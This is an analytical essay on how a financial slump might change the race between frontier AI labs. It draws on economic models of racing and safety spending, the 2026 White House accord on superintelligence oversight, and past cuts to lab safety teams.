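*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Unless that happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

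The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond the safe level, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

The model also gives a condition for restraint to leave two level firms better off. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, it has to exceed

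(1 − g) × (yearly growth in each firm's profit when both race).

Suppose that profit growth is 20% and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Restraint is then worthwhile once the risk exceeds 10% a year. If a slump cut profit growth to 10%, that threshold would fall to 5%. Even above the threshold, the firms might not hold back, since each might still do better by racing while the other waits.

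A slump could also make labs more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are more likely to race when they discount the future heavily. A lab that may run out of money next year has little reason to protect profits it would earn in five years.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Low trust has the same effect, because neither firm gains anything by waiting for a rival it thinks may be the kind that never stops.

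In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge is dangerous because learning that a rival is close behind gives a lab a reason to cut corners. These papers are compatible with that result because they concern a lab's ability to see that a rival has slowed down, which gives it a reason to slow down too. After a bust, monitoring would be easier in one respect, because each survivor would have fewer rivals to watch. But a lab funded by its parent company's advertising income could keep a strong model to itself for longer than one that has to sell access to pay its bills. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer capabilities stay hidden before deployment, the harder it is to sustain restraint.

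### Fewer firms and fewer resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the paper, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

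When enough firms compete, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to hurt the firm more than help it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Whether a shortage of resources is good for safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Less money per firm always delays AGI. In a crowded race it also makes AGI safer, but with only a few firms it makes AGI more dangerous, because they spend less on safety too. So a pullback might help at first, by removing firms, and then do harm by leaving the remaining firms short of money. Nobody has measured the critical number for real labs, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

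The researchers therefore see merit in limiting the number of competitors while financially supporting those that remain. They also find that a publicly funded project that put safety before speed could make private firms more cautious. A bailout would count as such a project only if the government attached safety conditions.

### How much slower two labs would go

Gan (2026) quantifies these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

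| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, smaller prize | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs under a rule that binds them all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan calls these figures an illustrative scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would put half their compute into research. If three racing labs faced a 25% chance of catastrophe, a binding rule would lower it to about 4%, so racing would add 21 percentage points instead of 69. The comparisons between rows are more informative than any single number, although they also depend on the assumptions.

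The large drop from three labs to two is a good example. Gan assumes that each lab is responsible for half of the industry's danger when there are two labs, and a third when there are three, so each of two labs has more reason to be careful. In another case, Gan keeps all three labs but has one almost stop research. The other two then reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A lab that stopped for lack of money would have much the same effect as one that stopped on principle, so this smaller response may be a better guide to what would happen if one lab failed.

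In the model, each lab's compute also stays the same when a competitor disappears. In a real bust, the survivors might buy or rent the failed lab's machines and go faster.

### A smaller prize and a greater need for cash

Gan measures the prize relative to what a lab would be worth without it. The prize is three times that value in the main scenario and equal to it in the smaller-prize case. If a crash halved both the prize and that value, the labs in the model would race exactly as hard as before, because what they could win and what they could lose in a catastrophe would both halve. The contest at the start of this section gives a different result because its labs compare the prize with the cost of compute, which doesn't fall with it. A pullback would therefore ease the race more reliably if it reduced the extra reward for coming first than if it reduced the value of AI companies generally.

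Gan's model also allows a rough comparison between a smaller prize and a greater need for cash. It measures pressure to race by how much one more month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. With N labs, that amount is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly rate at which labs discount the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. For three labs, this comes to about 8.3% a month, of which the contest supplies 7.5 points.

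Cutting π to 0.25, as in the smaller-prize case, lowers the pressure to 4.5%. If r then rose from 3% to 18% a year (1.5% a month), the pressure would return to 8.3%. Investors in a company close to running out of money could easily demand an 18% return. A large fall in the prize would probably slow a lab with a rich parent company, but a lab struggling to survive might race as hard as before.

Gan assumes that compute always doubles every six months, but a pullback would slow its growth. In an extreme case, compute would stop growing at the start of the takeoff period and the three labs would keep using half of it for research. By Gan's formulas, the period would then last about 32 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 63%. These estimates are rough because the labs might change how they used their compute. But they suggest that slower growth in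 compute would reduce the danger even if every lab stayed in the race, mainly by giving safety research more time.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding." Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start."

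The companies set deadlines for themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of December, each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

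Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. It could still reduce the danger if it led to more safety work. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% at all three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, which makes the benefit smaller. With the same safety share and a binding limit on capability research, the risk would be 4%.

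All the signatories made their promises when capital was plentiful, so a shortage of money would be a new test of the accord. Because the accord sets no penalties, a lab in trouble could give its auditor less to do, or let the contract lapse, and lose only its reputation. The accord mentions that "laws or regulations" may follow. A law could require labs to keep paying for audits during a slump, though Gan's objection about speed would still apply.

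### Cheap compute and safety spending

If a bust made compute cheap, labs could afford both more safety research and larger training runs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy compute for both purposes. When the competitors are alike, a lower price makes them less safe if performance scales faster than safety as labs add resources, and a higher price makes them safer only under that same condition.

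For example, suppose that doubling a lab's resources doubles the performance of its models but makes them only 50% safer. When compute becomes cheaper, the lab buys more of it for both performance and safety, and its models become more powerful faster than they become safer. If safety scaled faster than performance, cheaper compute would make the race safer.

Bigger training runs have reliably produced more capable models, but it is less clear that more chips alone produce safer ones. Gan likewise assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated compute. This suggests that cheap compute after a bust would improve capability more than safety. With AI agents, a lab could turn spare compute into safety work more easily than in 2023, but it would still have to choose to do so. It would have more reason to if customers or regulators demanded proof that its models were safe.

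Because of long contracts, a bust would make compute cheaper for some labs than for others. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing one competitor can make the race safer if that competitor is more productive than the rest, or much more concerned about safety. Helping one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes the race more dangerous. So a government could increase the danger by rescuing a lab because it seemed a little more careful than its rivals.

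### The costs of having fewer labs

These models mostly measure the chance of catastrophe and the firms' profits. They leave out who would control the technology if all went well. If only two labs were left, a customer or government that objected to one lab's conduct would have a single alternative. Either lab could win concessions by threatening to withhold a service that others depended on. Safety researchers who resigned in protest would have fewer places to work, and a flaw in one lab's AI would affect a larger share of users.

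Some legal scholars worry less about concentration. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a Minnesota Law Review article, points out that AI is highly innovative despite having only a few large companies. It argues that breaking up market power could raise prices and lower quality in the long run, because the hope of monopoly profits encourages innovation. The argument about consumers is reasonable, but it doesn't address political power, and faster innovation may not be a benefit in a dangerous race.

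With fewer labs, the industry could also learn less about what goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early deployment is more likely when firms use similar technology. A bust could make the surviving labs more alike, since they would hire researchers from the same failed labs and run the same chips.

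The remaining labs may also be unequal, and a lab that is losing may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. The evidence is limited because the researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis rather than predicting it, the race was short, and the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. But the result fits the concern about cash, since if a bust left one rich lab and one poor one, the poor one would be falling behind with little time to catch up.

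### What labs cut when money is short

None of the leading AI labs has yet had to cut deeply for lack of money, so there is little direct evidence about whether safety work would be cut first. The closest precedent comes from the last slump in technology shares. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, and had agreed only weeks earlier to invest billions more in OpenAI.

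OpenAI reorganized its safety work in 2026, when it was not short of money. In July it merged safety and research under one executive as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The changes are weak evidence about what a lab would do in a slump, but they show that a safety team can lose its independence even when money is plentiful.

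Cutting safety research would save little. If it uses 5% of a lab's compute, as Gan assumes, ending it would cover only an eighth of a 40% cut in compute. A lab short of money would be more tempted to save time by cutting safety testing short. With six months of cash left, it might be able to pay for a three-month safety test but not to wait three months for the revenue from a new model. It could then release the model before testing was finished, even if it kept all its safety researchers.
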